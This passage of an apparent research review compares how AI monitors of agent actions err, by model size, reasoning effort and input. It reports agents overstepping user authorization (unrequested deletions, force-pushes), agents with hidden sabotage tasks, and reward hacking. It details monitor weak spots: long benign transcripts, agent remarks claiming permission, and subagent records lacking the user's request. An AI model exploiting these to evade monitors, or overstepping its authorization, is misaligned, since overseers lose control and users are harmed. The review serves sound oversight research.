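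Across the 22 models, lower miss rates tended to go with higher false-alarm rates, with a correlation of −0.54. The stronger model also missed less but raised more false alarms in three within-family comparisons: Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5-Mini with GPT-5-Nano, and Qwen3-14B with Qwen3-0.6B. Llama 3.1 was an exception, as its 70-billion-parameter version did better than the 8-billion one on both measures, but those two had the highest false-alarm rates of all the models.

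Yang and colleagues report miss and false-alarm rates for four models, each tested with two prompts. One prompt requires only a verdict, and the other also requires quoted evidence for any misbehavior the monitor reports. Half the cases are harmful, so the average of the two rates is roughly the share of all cases that a monitor got wrong.

| Monitor | Misses, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | All errors, verdict only | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence | All errors, with evidence |
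|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 34% | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 29% | 13% | 53% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 25.5% | 7% | 58% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 34.5% | 20% | 36% | 28% |

With the verdict-only prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash has fewer misses and fewer false alarms than DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-14B, so switching models can reduce both kinds of error. But the ranking depends on the prompt. Qwen3-14B makes the most errors of the four models when it gives only a verdict, and the fewest when it has to quote evidence. With the evidence prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash misses almost nothing but flags more than half of the harmless cases.

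Error rates also differ by category. With the verdict-only prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of safety and permission violations, 24% of sycophancy cases and 21% of specification gaming. It also flagged 55% of the harmless cases in the specification-gaming set. Some of the sycophancy cases are math problems. Accepting a wrong answer to one is a judgment error, however hard the problem is, because the problem contains the information needed to find the right answer.

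The benchmark provides little evidence about the strongest monitors because Yang and colleagues mostly tested models priced below $10 per million output tokens to limit costs.

### The same training at different sizes

Comparisons between companies' models mix many differences together. Training several sizes of one model family in the same way gives a cleaner test.

Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a monitor. Training on examples of secure and insecure code cut its misses on such code from 59% to 0% and its false alarms from 29% to 3%. On specification gaming in code, which this training did not cover, misses rose from 49% to 86%. After training on the full set of 153,581 examples, they were still 70%. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, misses on specification gaming rose from 43% to 90% after training on secure and insecure code, and were 78% after the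 full training.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the training generalizes poorly, but their false-alarm rates complicate this conclusion. After the full training, false alarms on specification gaming fell from 35% to 7% for the smaller model and from 47% to under 1% for the larger one. The average of the miss and false-alarm rates on these cases fell slightly, from 42% to 38.5% for the smaller model and from 45% to 39% for the larger. The training made both monitors much less likely to flag an unfamiliar kind of case, but not clearly worse at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. Doubling the size did not help, but the smaller model was apparently a later release, so even this pair differs in more than size.

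In a separate project in 2026, researchers trained monitors on up to about 8,700 agent trajectories, with explanations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and tested them on six datasets not used in training. Their main measure was partial AUC at false-alarm rates below 20%. Qwen3-32B scored higher than Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3.5-27B higher than Qwen3.5-4B. The larger model also scored higher in two other families, with sizes up to 120 billion parameters. Because both models in each pair had the same training and test input, these gains are good evidence that size itself removes some judgment errors.

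Accuracy also rose as the number of training examples increased from 204 to 8,688, quickly at first and then more slowly. Within a model family, the smaller model gained more from the extra data than the larger one, so data can make up for some of the difference in size. After training, Qwen3.5-27B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small commercial models that were given only a prompt. Larger commercial models given only a prompt did better still.

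Tests of guard models, which companies train to classify content or behavior as unsafe, give mixed results on whether larger models are more accurate. *TRACE* (2026) reports that accuracy consistently improves with size within a guard family, though its test covers unsafe content in language models' reasoning and answers. *UniGuard* (2026) reports only marginal gains from replacing a 0.6-billion-parameter base model with 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, and the 8-billion version did not consistently beat the 4-billion one. The paper attributes this to the structure of the training signal, which mattered more than size alone. All three models are small, so the results give little indication of how a much larger one would perform.

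### When size, training and release date change together

Sonnet 5 gave the unauthorized production run a score of 5, and Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2. The newer model may have more parameters, different training data, more training on agent sessions or a different standard for high scores. Anthropic changed several things between the two releases, and an outside researcher cannot vary them one at a time. So although newer and larger models do better in Apollo Research's results, the results do not identify the cause.

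Results from different studies are harder to compare, because the tests differ as well as the models. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's accuracy ranges from 66% to 94% across five agent-safety benchmarks. If one study tested an old model on the hardest of these and another tested a new model on the easiest, the new model would seem much better even if the two were equally good.

If Opus 4.8 separates harmful from harmless trajectories over many shared cases where Haiku 4.5 confuses them, the trajectories contained enough information to tell them apart, whatever made Opus 4.8 better. When all 16 models score trajectories badly, comparing the models can't show whether that information was there. To find out whether a missing fact caused the errors, a researcher has to keep the model fixed and change what it reads.

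## Comparisons of the same monitor with more and less reasoning

More reasoning doesn't add facts to the record a monitor reads. So if the same model makes fewer errors on the same trajectories when it reasons more, the record already held enough information to avoid the errors that disappeared. An unchanged error rate is harder to interpret because it could have several causes.

### Thinking on and off

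Apollo Research's 16 monitors each scored the same trajectories with thinking off and with thinking set to high. For small models, thinking raised the rank correlation with the reference scores by 0.06 to 0.09. For most frontier models, the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Opus 4.8's correlation rose by 0.012, and its average error fell by 0.12 points on the ten-point scale. GPT-5.5's average error fell by 0.05 points, but its ranking did not measurably improve, and each trajectory cost $0.10 more to score.

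The small models' gains show that some of their errors were avoidable. Rank correlation doesn't change when all the scores move up or down together, so thinking must have improved how these models ranked the trajectories. Part of the improvement may come from steadier scoring rather than better understanding, since small models' scores vary more from run to run.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't allow thinking to be turned off completely, so Apollo Research compared the high setting with the minimum amount of thinking. It treats the measured gains as lower bounds.

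Apollo required a written rationale at both settings, and tentatively explains the frontier results by suggesting that this rationale may already have provided most of the benefit of reasoning. This explanation fits the frontier models better than the small ones, which had to write the same kind of rationale and still gained from thinking. Perhaps small models write worse rationales and so have more to gain from thinking.

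### With and without a written rationale

Later the same month, Apollo Research ran an experiment directly relevant to this explanation, reported in *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026). It covered three models, 1,094 trajectories and three levels of thinking. One prompt told the monitor to reason in writing before scoring, by summarizing the context, separating the agent's actions from the user's, and listing and analyzing every possible violation. The other prompt left out both these steps and the written reasoning. The table gives the average error in points, calculated from Apollo's figures.

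| Monitor | With rationale: off | With rationale: medium | With rationale: high | Without: off | Without: medium | Without: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.31 | 1.09 | 1.06 |

With the written rationale, extra thinking made almost no difference on average. Without the rationale, medium thinking cut the average error by about 0.21 points. Going from medium to high cut it by less than 0.04 more, which is within the range that Apollo Research attributes to noise. A test with thinking only on or off would have shown the total gain but not that most of it came by the medium setting. Of the three models averaged, only Sonnet 4.6 kept improving at the high setting.

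For these three models, then, thinking and a written rationale seem largely interchangeable. Monitors with high thinking and no rationale did slightly worse than monitors with a rationale and no thinking, but the prompt without the procedure also lacked useful instructions, such as lists of acceptable and unacceptable behavior. When Apollo stopped the written reasoning but kept the instructions, the average error rose by 0.25 points, compared with 0.33 when it removed both. The missing instructions could therefore explain the small gap.

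If more thinking doesn't reduce a monitor's error, the error isn't necessarily as low as it can get. On instruction-following violations, the average error with the rationale rose from 1.16 to 1.24 as thinking went from off to high. On the same trajectories, with high thinking and no rationale, it was 1.04, so a different prompt removed some of the error that extra thinking had not. This difference may be partly chance, since there were only about 220 trajectories of each type.

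More thinking can also raise or lower a monitor's scores without changing their order much. On deletions, GPT-5.4's average error with the rationale rose from 0.71 to 0.96 as thinking went from off to high, while its rank correlation fell only from 0.90 to 0.88. An operator could probably offset most of this shift in scores by moving the threshold.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests a different kind of judge at several levels of reasoning effort. These models judge whether an agent operating a computer is making progress. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort came within about 3 percentage points of human accuracy at judging whether subgoals were complete. But models sometimes did better with no reasoning than with a little. More effort generally made two models worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, apparently because they became too optimistic.

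Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at detecting risks and working out what the user intended. They don't compare levels of reasoning effort, so it's unclear what Codex's monitor loses by running at low effort. OpenAI has found that more compute helps a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning, but that is a different task from judging its actions.

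### A fast pass followed by a slow one

Claude Code's monitor runs Sonnet 4.6 in two passes over the same input, and only the second pass writes out reasoning. Adding the second pass cuts false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises misses from 6.6% to 17%.

The second pass can only clear actions that the first pass flagged, so every miss it adds is a harmful action that the first pass had caught. These added misses account for about 10 of the 17 percentage points in the miss rate. The second pass cleared about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct alarms.

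This looks like good judgment, but a higher threshold would also clear more false alarms than correct ones. Signal detection theory has an index, $d'$, that separates the two effects under certain assumptions:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, and $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The index $d'$ assumes that the monitor gives every action a hidden score, and that the scores of harmful and harmless actions follow two normal curves of equal width. The value of $d'$ is the distance between the centers of the curves. Moving the threshold for flagging doesn't change that distance.

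For the first pass, $d'$ is $z(0.934) - z(0.085) = 1.51 + 1.37$, or about 2.9. For the whole pipeline, it is $z(0.83) - z(0.004) = 0.95 + 2.65$, or about 3.6. Under these assumptions, the pipeline separates harmful actions from harmless ones better and also applies a higher threshold. If Anthropic had used the first pass alone and made it stricter until its false-alarm rate fell to 0.4%, the first pass would have missed about 41% of the harmful actions.

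This result depends heavily on the assumption of equal width. If the harmful actions' scores were about 2.3 times as spread out as the harmless ones', a higher threshold alone would produce both pairs of rates, and the reasoning would not have helped the monitor tell the two kinds of action apart. The harmful actions' scores could well be more spread out, since some of these actions are blatant and others depend on a subtle reading of what the user allowed, but 2.3 is a large ratio.

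Anthropic also measured misses on only 52 overeager actions, so 17% is about nine cases. The 6.6% figure doesn't match any whole number of cases (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), and Anthropic doesn't explain why. The false-alarm rates come from a separate set of 10,000 tool calls by the company's employees, and the calculation combines the two sets as if they came from the same population. Anthropic tuned the first pass on the same 52 actions, which probably lowers its measured miss rate and understates the gain from reasoning.

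On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. Combining these miss rates with the same false-alarm rates gives an increase in $d'$ from about 3.5 to 4.2. The gain is similar, but it isn't independent confirmation because it comes mostly from the false-alarm rates.

The two passes differ in more than reasoning, which is the comparison's biggest weakness. The first pass's prompt ends with an instruction to "err on the side of blocking", while the second pass's includes one to reason carefully. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Anthropic would also need to test a one-token answer without the instruction to favor blocking, and a reasoned answer with it. Reasoning could still plausibly improve discrimination. In the Apollo experiment, Sonnet 4.6's average error without a written rationale fell by about a quarter when thinking went from off to high.

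Reasoning also introduced some errors by clearing about five of the 52 harmful actions that the first pass had flagged. The first pass may have flagged them out of caution, so its flags don't prove that the monitor had enough information to block them. Anthropic thinks that in most of the misses it examined, the monitor recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented.

### What a flat response to more reasoning implies

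If a monitor misses 20% of harmful deletions at low, medium and high reasoning effort, missing context could be the reason. For example, more reasoning can't reveal who owns a job if the record doesn't show it.

A fixed bias would look the same, since a monitor that treats damage to internal systems as minor may use the extra reasoning to justify that view. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes something similar in models that decide whether to refuse a request. Once a short opening of the model's thinking was fixed, the rest tended to follow the decision already under way. Monitors may not behave this way, but if they do, that would explain why a bias persists with more reasoning.

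The curve could also be flat because the prompt already makes the monitor reason in writing. Removing the written rationale and then varying the reasoning effort tests this, and Apollo's results support this explanation for three models. But it only explains why more thinking doesn't help, not why the monitors were still about one point from the reference on average.

Some of that remaining error may come from mistakes in the reference scores. In Apollo Research's larger test, the rank correlation between Sonnet 5's and Opus 4.8's scores was 0.93, higher than any model's correlation with the reference. The two models may agree because they share a bias, but if some reference scores are wrong, better reasoning would not bring a monitor's scores closer to them.

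To tell missing context from bias, a researcher could run the monitor at each effort level with and without the deciding fact. In the cluster example, this would mean adding the name of the job's owner:

- If the misses disappear at every level, the monitor probably lacked the name.
- If the monitor still allows the deletion at every level, a bias is more likely.
- If the misses disappear only at high effort, the monitor needed both the name and enough reasoning to use it.

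The researcher should also compare individual verdicts, because an average can stay flat while verdicts change in opposite directions. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that higher effort often raised agents' overall success across four benchmarks, but sometimes made them fail tasks they had solved at lower effort. Similarly, a monitor that misses 20% of deletions at every effort level may miss different deletions at each one. This could be because its judgment improves on some deletions and worsens on others, or just because its guesses vary between runs.

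None of these experiments varied both how much the monitors reasoned and what information they had. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) varied what monitors read, while leaving reasoning on at its default level for every model that supports it. The monitors judged whether security-testing agents stayed within the limits set by the user. With only a general policy and the proposed action, the median monitor caught 0.5% of the violations. When the monitors also had the user's request, they caught between 60% and 94%. Reasoning at the default level clearly did not make up for the missing request, but the experiment can't show how much of the improvement depended on reasoning.

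## Experiments that change what the monitor reads

These experiments keep the model the same and change only its input. Adding text can supply a missing fact. Cutting text, or surrounding a dangerous action with harmless activity, tests whether the monitor can use the facts it already has. Researchers have tried all of these changes, but with different models and tasks, so the direction of their results is easier to compare than the size.

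### Giving a code reviewer the whole repository

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes what OpenAI's automated reviewer needs to read when it comments on proposed code changes. The reviewer looks for bugs and vulnerabilities, while an action monitor looks for harmful or unauthorized actions, but both can lack the information they need to decide a case. Most earlier attempts at automated review gave the model only the diff, which lists the lines that a change adds and removes, and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. A change can look correct in the diff and still break a function in another file that relied on the old behavior.

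OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) compares GPT-5 reviewing code from the diff alone with GPT-5 that could also open the rest of the repository and run code. Both reviewed recent changes to popular open-source projects, and experienced software engineers judged whether each review comment was correct and whether it was important. With only the diff, GPT-5 found numerous high-impact issues but also raised many false alarms. With the extra access, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

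The extra access reduced both missed bugs and false alarms, so a different threshold can't explain the result. OpenAI can move its reviewer's threshold by instructing it to report only the most critical and certain problems, to share as many findings as possible, or something in between, but each move reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

Some of the gain probably came from facts that the diff lacked, such as which other files call the changed function. The effect of running code is harder to classify, because a good enough reader could often predict what a program does from its source and inputs. For GPT-5, running the code may have replaced a difficult inference with an observation, in which case the avoided error was one of judgment. OpenAI added repository access and code execution together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

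The engineers also graded only the comments a reviewer had made, so a critical bug that every version overlooked would not appear in the results. The results therefore don't give a true miss rate.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5-Codex for code review, which improved the results further, so access to the repository had evidently not removed every avoidable error. Within OpenAI, authors now change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is only a rough measure of accuracy, because an author may act on a wrong comment or ignore a correct one.

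### Actions, reasoning or selected passages

Giving a monitor more text doesn't always help it detect sabotage. In *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, Arike, Moreno and colleagues (2026) gave monitors different parts of the same runs. In the harmful runs, the agent had a hidden task in addition to the user's. The runs came from three test environments: *SHADE Arena*, a set of machine-learning projects, and a set of single-step programming problems. Each monitor read the agent's actions, its written reasoning, both, or passages that a model had selected, and then gave a suspicion score.

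Giving the monitor only actions produced the worst results in five of the eight combinations of monitor and environment, and the best in none. Giving it the fullest input, actions and reasoning together, produced the best results in only one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on *SHADE Arena*. Selected passages produced the best results in the other seven.

The poor results from actions alone suggest that the actions often contained too little information. An agent's reasoning can include a purpose that its code doesn't reveal. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports several examples from question answering in which a 1.4-billion-parameter model's final answer didn't mention the cue that had influenced it, but its reasoning explicitly linked the cue to the answer.

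Reasoning may also help by drawing attention to a suspicious line of code that the monitor could have understood without it. Comparing actions with and without reasoning can't separate these two effects, so it doesn't show how many of the action-only misses were missing-context errors.

The results are easier to interpret when the monitor scores selected passages. One model, the extractor, reads the actions and reasoning and copies out the passages that bear on whether the run is suspicious. Another, the evaluator, scores the run using those passages and the description of the user's task. Arike and colleagues tested this method on the programming problems with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they found that it increased the share of harmful runs caught by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best approach.

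The extractor only copies from the record, so the errors that disappeared must have been avoidable from the original text. It is less certain that the shorter text removed them, because the method also uses two model calls where a single monitor uses one. With the larger GPT-4.1 as evaluator and GPT-4.1-mini still extracting, the gain rose to 31.5 points.

The transcripts suggest one reason why the monitor did worse with the full record. Agents were often open about the second task, and sometimes quoted it word for word. The monitor then tended to conclude that the user had asked for it, even though the user's full instructions were in its input. When the monitor saw fewer of the agent's remarks, it was usually better at noticing that the agent's behavior didn't match the instructions.

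Extraction worked less well on *SHADE Arena*, where the extractor fairly often classified the second task as harmless and so left out the most suspicious passages. The resulting error is one of missing context if only the evaluator's input is considered, since no reader could reliably judge the run from what remained. For the system as a whole it is a judgment error, because the extractor had the passages and discarded them. Classifying the errors of a multi-stage monitor therefore requires specifying which stage's input counts.

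These runs were also short by current standards, at roughly 1,000 to 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the monitors are now old. GPT-4.1-mini gained more from selected passages than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in every environment, so newer monitors may gain less on runs of this length.

An operator can also limit the input to the most recent steps. *StepShield* (2026) tested this on runs of up to 20 steps. A language model that read only the current step caught 58% of the harmful cases. It caught 60% with the three preceding steps, 62% with five and 60% with all of them. The history added at most four percentage points, so most of what the model could use was in the current step. The paper recommends including five preceding steps, but differences of two percentage points are a weak basis for choosing a number.

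### Leaving out the agent's explanations

Claude Code's monitor does not read the agent's messages or the tool results. Anthropic chose this input after testing several, and found that the monitor did worse on real overeager actions when it read both as well. The company thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict. Anthropic gives no figures for this comparison, which used the same 52 actions as the 17% miss rate.

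Tool results can contain useful facts, such as the list of owners in the cluster example, but Anthropic's monitor apparently lost more from reading the rest of the added text than it gained from those facts. Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results at the same time, so the comparison can't show which of them did the harm. If it was the messages, a monitor that read the tool results but not the messages might do better, although it would also be exposed to any hostile instructions in files and web pages.

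Another version read only the tool calls, without the user's messages. It missed the fewest overeager actions of any version, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Without the request, an authorized force-push looks the same as an unauthorized one, and this monitor tended to block both. The monitors that Caldwell and colleagues tested without the user's request tended to allow actions instead, and let almost every violation through. Whether the missing request leads to false alarms or misses depends on what the monitor does when it can't tell if an action was authorized.

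A user's request can also be missing from the record when an agent delegates work. Claude Code can start a subagent, a second agent that carries out part of the task. In the subagent's record, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever the first agent asked for appears to have the user's approval. If the user said "clean up my branches" and the first agent told the subagent to delete every remote branch, a monitor reading only the subagent's record would see the deletion as the user's request. Anthropic therefore also runs the monitor when the first agent delegates, while the user's message is still in the transcript. A stronger model reading the subagent's record could not replace this check, because that record doesn't contain the user's message.

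*No One Monitor Fits All* changed the input more radically. It compared five models and five monitoring strategies, including ones based on interrogation and on debate between models, on two types of task. Averaged over all the models, blind debate gave the best results, even though its judge reads only the debaters' arguments and never the trajectory itself.

More context hurt performance on the tasks that involved reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way that the task's designer did not intend. On these tasks, the agent's own reasoning could mislead the judges. The debaters' arguments can draw only on the trajectory and the debaters' general knowledge. So when a judge does better with the arguments than with the trajectory, the trajectory probably contained enough information and the judge failed to use it.

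The effect varied greatly between models. GPT-4o gained 0.31 in AUC from blind debate, so it must have started at 0.69 or lower, since AUC can't exceed 1. GPT-5 needed only direct monitoring, and GPT-4o-mini gained less than the stronger models from any strategy. In Arike and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, the weaker monitor gained more from a filtered input. One explanation that would fit both results is that a weak model can use a short list of quotations but can't weigh two opposing arguments, while a very strong model isn't misled to begin with, but two comparisons with different tasks are not enough to test this.

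### Dangerous actions in long transcripts

Monitors of coding agents often have to classify transcripts of more than 500,000 tokens, but earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely included transcripts longer than 100,000 (Martin and Roger, *Classifier Context Rot*, 2026). In one of the paper's datasets, monitors had to notice a coding agent's subtly dangerous actions, shown either on their own or after 800,000 tokens of benign activity. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the actions 2 to 30 times more often in the long transcripts.

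The long transcript still contains the evidence that was enough to identify the action on its own, so missing context doesn't explain these added misses. Earlier activity can change the right verdict, for instance when the user gave permission at the start of the session, but 800,000 tokens of benign work do not make a dangerous action safe, and a careful reader could ignore them.

A rough calculation from these ratios suggests that, for these monitors on this dataset, at least half of the misses in very long transcripts were actions that the same monitor caught when they appeared alone. That share is at least half if the monitor's miss rate doubles in long transcripts, and at least 29 in 30 if it rises thirtyfold.

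That calculation is weak because a monitor may have caught some of the short cases by giving high suspicion scores in general. Length could also lower a monitor's suspicion scores for all actions, in which case a lower threshold for long transcripts would recover some of the misses. In both cases, the transcript contains the information needed to judge the action.

Martin and Roger found that prompting techniques, such as reminding the monitor of its task at regular intervals throughout the transcript, recovered part of the loss. The reminders add no information about what the agent did, so the transcript already contained enough to avoid any misses they prevented. Martin and Roger suggest that better post-training, which shapes how a model follows instructions, could recover more. They also warn that tests without long transcripts are likely to overestimate how well monitors perform.

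Another remedy would be to split a transcript into pieces and have the monitor judge each one separately. That suits an action that is dangerous on its own. It would work badly for the cluster job if the list of owners and the delete command were in different pieces, because the monitor, which might overlook the list in a full transcript, wouldn't have it at all when judging the command.

Monitors could miss a dangerous action in a long transcript because the action makes up a smaller share of the text, or because the text is longer in absolute terms. *LongGuard* (2026) separates these effects for guardrails, models that classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. One of its tests surrounds an unsafe sample with neutral text, so the unsafe share falls as the length grows. A control test repeats the unsafe sample until the text reaches the same length, which keeps the share constant.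 If a guardrail fails only in the first test, the smaller share is the problem. Martin and Roger's comparison resembles the first test, so it combines the two effects. When the monitored system is an agent, a long record of good behavior could also lead the monitor to trust it. Replacing that record with unrelated text of the same length would test this.

Comparing naturally short and long runs is a less reliable way to measure the effect of length than adding text to the same case. In *StepShield*, a language-model judge's score for timely detection was 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps and 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20, but the longer runs may have contained harder cases.

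In an experiment in *The Oversight Gap* (2026), transcript length affected accuracy only when the monitors had the information they needed to classify the transcripts. In one condition, the transcripts of both classes looked alike, so a monitor could not tell from a single transcript which class it belonged to. Accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%, about chance, as the transcripts grew from 2 to 64 turns. In the other condition, the monitors received a pair of transcripts and a rule for judging them, which made the task solvable. Length then affected accuracy, but only for some of the models. Two of the seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this drop.

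The average over the seven monitors falls smoothly with length, but no individual monitor follows that pattern. An operator who plans to use a monitor on long sessions therefore has to test that model on long sessions. The comparison also suggests that adding irrelevant text can help diagnose errors. If the added text makes a monitor worse, the monitor must have been using information in the original text that it fails to use in the longer version, because extra text would not worsen a monitor that was guessing from the start.

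### Lacking a fact, failing to find it and being misled

Suppose three monitors each allow an agent to delete Dana's job:

- Monitor A never receives the list of owners.
- Monitor B receives the list 600,000 tokens before the delete command and doesn't connect the two.
- Monitor C finds Dana's name, but also reads a remark by the agent that the user has taken over her jobs, and accepts this without checking whether the user said so.

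The results would show three identical misses, but only monitor A's was caused by missing context. Giving monitor A the list could correct its error, but a better model could not. Monitor B might succeed with a shorter transcript, and monitor C might succeed without the agent's remark. A better model could also help monitors B and C.

A monitor can be misled and lack a fact at the same time. The agent's remark about Dana's jobs may be true, and the agent may have read it in a message that Monitor C doesn't see. Monitor C then can't verify the claim. Whether it made a judgment error depends on how it should treat unverified claims. Anthropic's rules count only the user's own words as permission, so under those rules it should have blocked the deletion.

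*Back to Basics* gives some idea of how often monitors fail to find a harmful action and how often they find it but misjudge it. It tested six relatively weak monitors on runs in which a much stronger agent had a hidden harmful task. The monitors used the extract-and-evaluate method, first on the plain transcript and then with hints generated by automated tools. Security scanners flagged patterns such as exposed credentials, and another tool linked steps that used the same file. A third compared the agent's actions with a list of allowed and prohibited operations that a small model drew up from the user's request.

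All the hints came from the transcript and the request, so they gave the monitor no new information about the run. The scanners' rules did add some general security knowledge that a weak model might lack. Claude Opus 5 sorted 1,200 failures on the plain transcripts, 200 for each monitor.

| What went wrong | Failures without hints | Corrected with hints |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor didn't notice the harmful action | 621 | 149 (24.0%) |
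| It noticed only part of a harmful sequence | 34 | 7 (20.6%) |
| It described the harm but accepted an innocent explanation | 273 | 63 (23.1%) |
| It recognized the harm but scored it too low | 272 | 86 (31.6%) |

In 52% of the failures, the monitor missed the harmful action. In another 45%, it found the action but treated it as acceptable or scored it too low. Anthropic describes most of the misses it examined in Claude Code in a similar way. The proportions would probably differ for ordinary overeager actions, because the designers of this benchmark made its attacks especially hard to notice.

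The hints corrected about a quarter of the failures. Some of these corrections may be luck, because a monitor that failed on a case may get it right on a second attempt even without the hint. But the hints also improved AUC for all six monitors. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, they increased the share of harmful runs caught for five of the six, by as much as 19 percentage points.

With hints, the monitors rarely overlooked the harmful action, and the more capable ones almost never did. Yet only 24% of the cases they had overlooked without hints became successes. In many of the others, the monitor noticed the action but then accepted an innocent explanation or gave too low a score. A monitor that misses a fact may therefore have a second weakness that appears only once it finds the fact, which is one reason that supplying a fact the monitor needed can leave its verdict unchanged.

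A stronger model helped much more as the evaluator, which weighs the evidence, than as the extractor, which finds it, although hints had already identified much of the evidence. With these hints and GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the AUC was 0.68. Replacing only the extractor with GPT-5.4 Mini left the AUC at 0.68, while replacing only the evaluator raised it to 0.80, close to the 0.81 reached with GPT-5.4 Mini in both roles. The test covered 400 runs, and Qwen3.6-Flash showed a similar pattern.

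Organizing the record better can also help monitors find evidence. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* that linking related evidence helped, on average, across inputs of different lengths.

A more direct way to separate these errors is to estimate how well any reader could do with the same text. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) does this for monitors that read an agent's unfinished reasoning and predict whether it will follow a hostile instruction planted in its input. Two weaker monitors, GPT-4o and DeepSeek, fell below the estimated ceiling in all 15 comparisons, by 0.09 to 0.28 in AUC. The ceiling was estimated from the same text the monitors read, so missing context can't explain the gap. On banking tasks, DeepSeek's gap shrank from 0.22–0.25 to 0.08–0.11 when the prompt asked it to predict the agent's next tool call first, even though the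 text it judged was the same.

Researchers can make this kind of estimate because the outcome is something the agent does, so they can let the agent continue and observe it. Running the agent again would not reveal whether Dana agreed to the deletion. For questions of permission, a researcher therefore has to know the answer in advance and control whether the monitor receives it.

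## A benchmark where the deciding fact is visible, omitted or stated later

AgentMonBench, which Sun and colleagues released in October 2026, comes closer to controlling the deciding fact. It tests oversight of ordinary software work, not sabotage, and its monitors look for decisions a user should check rather than actions to block. The benchmark has three parts with 100 examples each. In the first, a document states the requirement that matters. In the second, the researchers deleted it, and in the third, the user objects only after the monitor's record ends. However, no case appears both with and without the fact.

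### What the monitors had to find

SilentSwap and SpecGAP both use software repositories that come with a detailed document of what the program should do. For SilentSwap, language models made five small changes to each program so that it no longer matched its document. For instance, a program that should score answers by exact match might score them by similarity of meaning. Each change had to pass the repository's existing tests and fail a new test for the original behavior. The monitor is given the document and the code, is told that there are exactly five changes, and has to describe and locate each one. Because running the code confirmed every change, label errors should be rarer here than in benchmarks whose labels rest on opinion alone.

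SpecGAP removes 484 requirements from the document and leaves the code unchanged. The monitor has to find behavior that the code implements but the document no longer states, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions, and propose a question for the user.

A reader can notice that a deciding fact is missing even when they can't work out what it is. In one of the paper's case studies, a plan asked an agent to choose a setting for a classifier without saying whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases found) mattered more. One setting raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 but cut recall from 1.00 to 0.33. No reader could work out the user's priority from the plan, but a careful reader could notice that it was missing and ask.

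FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions and cuts each one just before the user objected, for example by correcting the agent or rejecting its approach. The monitor must name the one decision that the user most needed to confirm and cite one or two passages as evidence. For instance, while cleaning up a session, an agent might have deleted saved data that the user wanted to keep. FeedbackTrace excludes cases that depend on information unavailable before the objection.

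So the evidence for the reference answer is available in all three parts. SpecGAP omits the requirement but includes the code that implements it, and FeedbackTrace hides the objection but shows the decision that provoked it.

### How Luna, Terra and Sol compare

Three of the eight monitors belong to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, which allows a comparison within one generation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a cheaper model and Luna as the cheapest, and calls them three model sizes. Raschka, who writes about language models, loosely interprets the tiers as differences in both size and training budget. In OpenAI's own results, Sol leads Terra and Terra leads Luna on most tests. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports the same order on an independent index, with scores of 59, 55 and 51 at maximum reasoning effort.

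However, Sun and colleagues ran all three with reasoning off, which makes a large difference. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs Claude Sonnet 5* gives Terra a score of 57 with maximum effort and 35 without reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Claude Sonnet 5* shows Luna falling from 37 to 16 on a later version of the index, whose scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. The order of strength is probably the same without reasoning, but these figures don't establish that.

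The table gives their scores, from 0 to 1, on the original inputs. Two language models graded the descriptions, and those scores are averages of the two models' grades. A program checked the code locations and the cited passages.

| Part | What the score measures | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SilentSwap | Understanding the changes | 0.268 | 0.583 | 0.598 |
| SilentSwap | Locating the changed lines | 0.403 | 0.417 | 0.464 |
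| SpecGAP | Finding the missing requirements | 0.250 | 0.275 | 0.456 |
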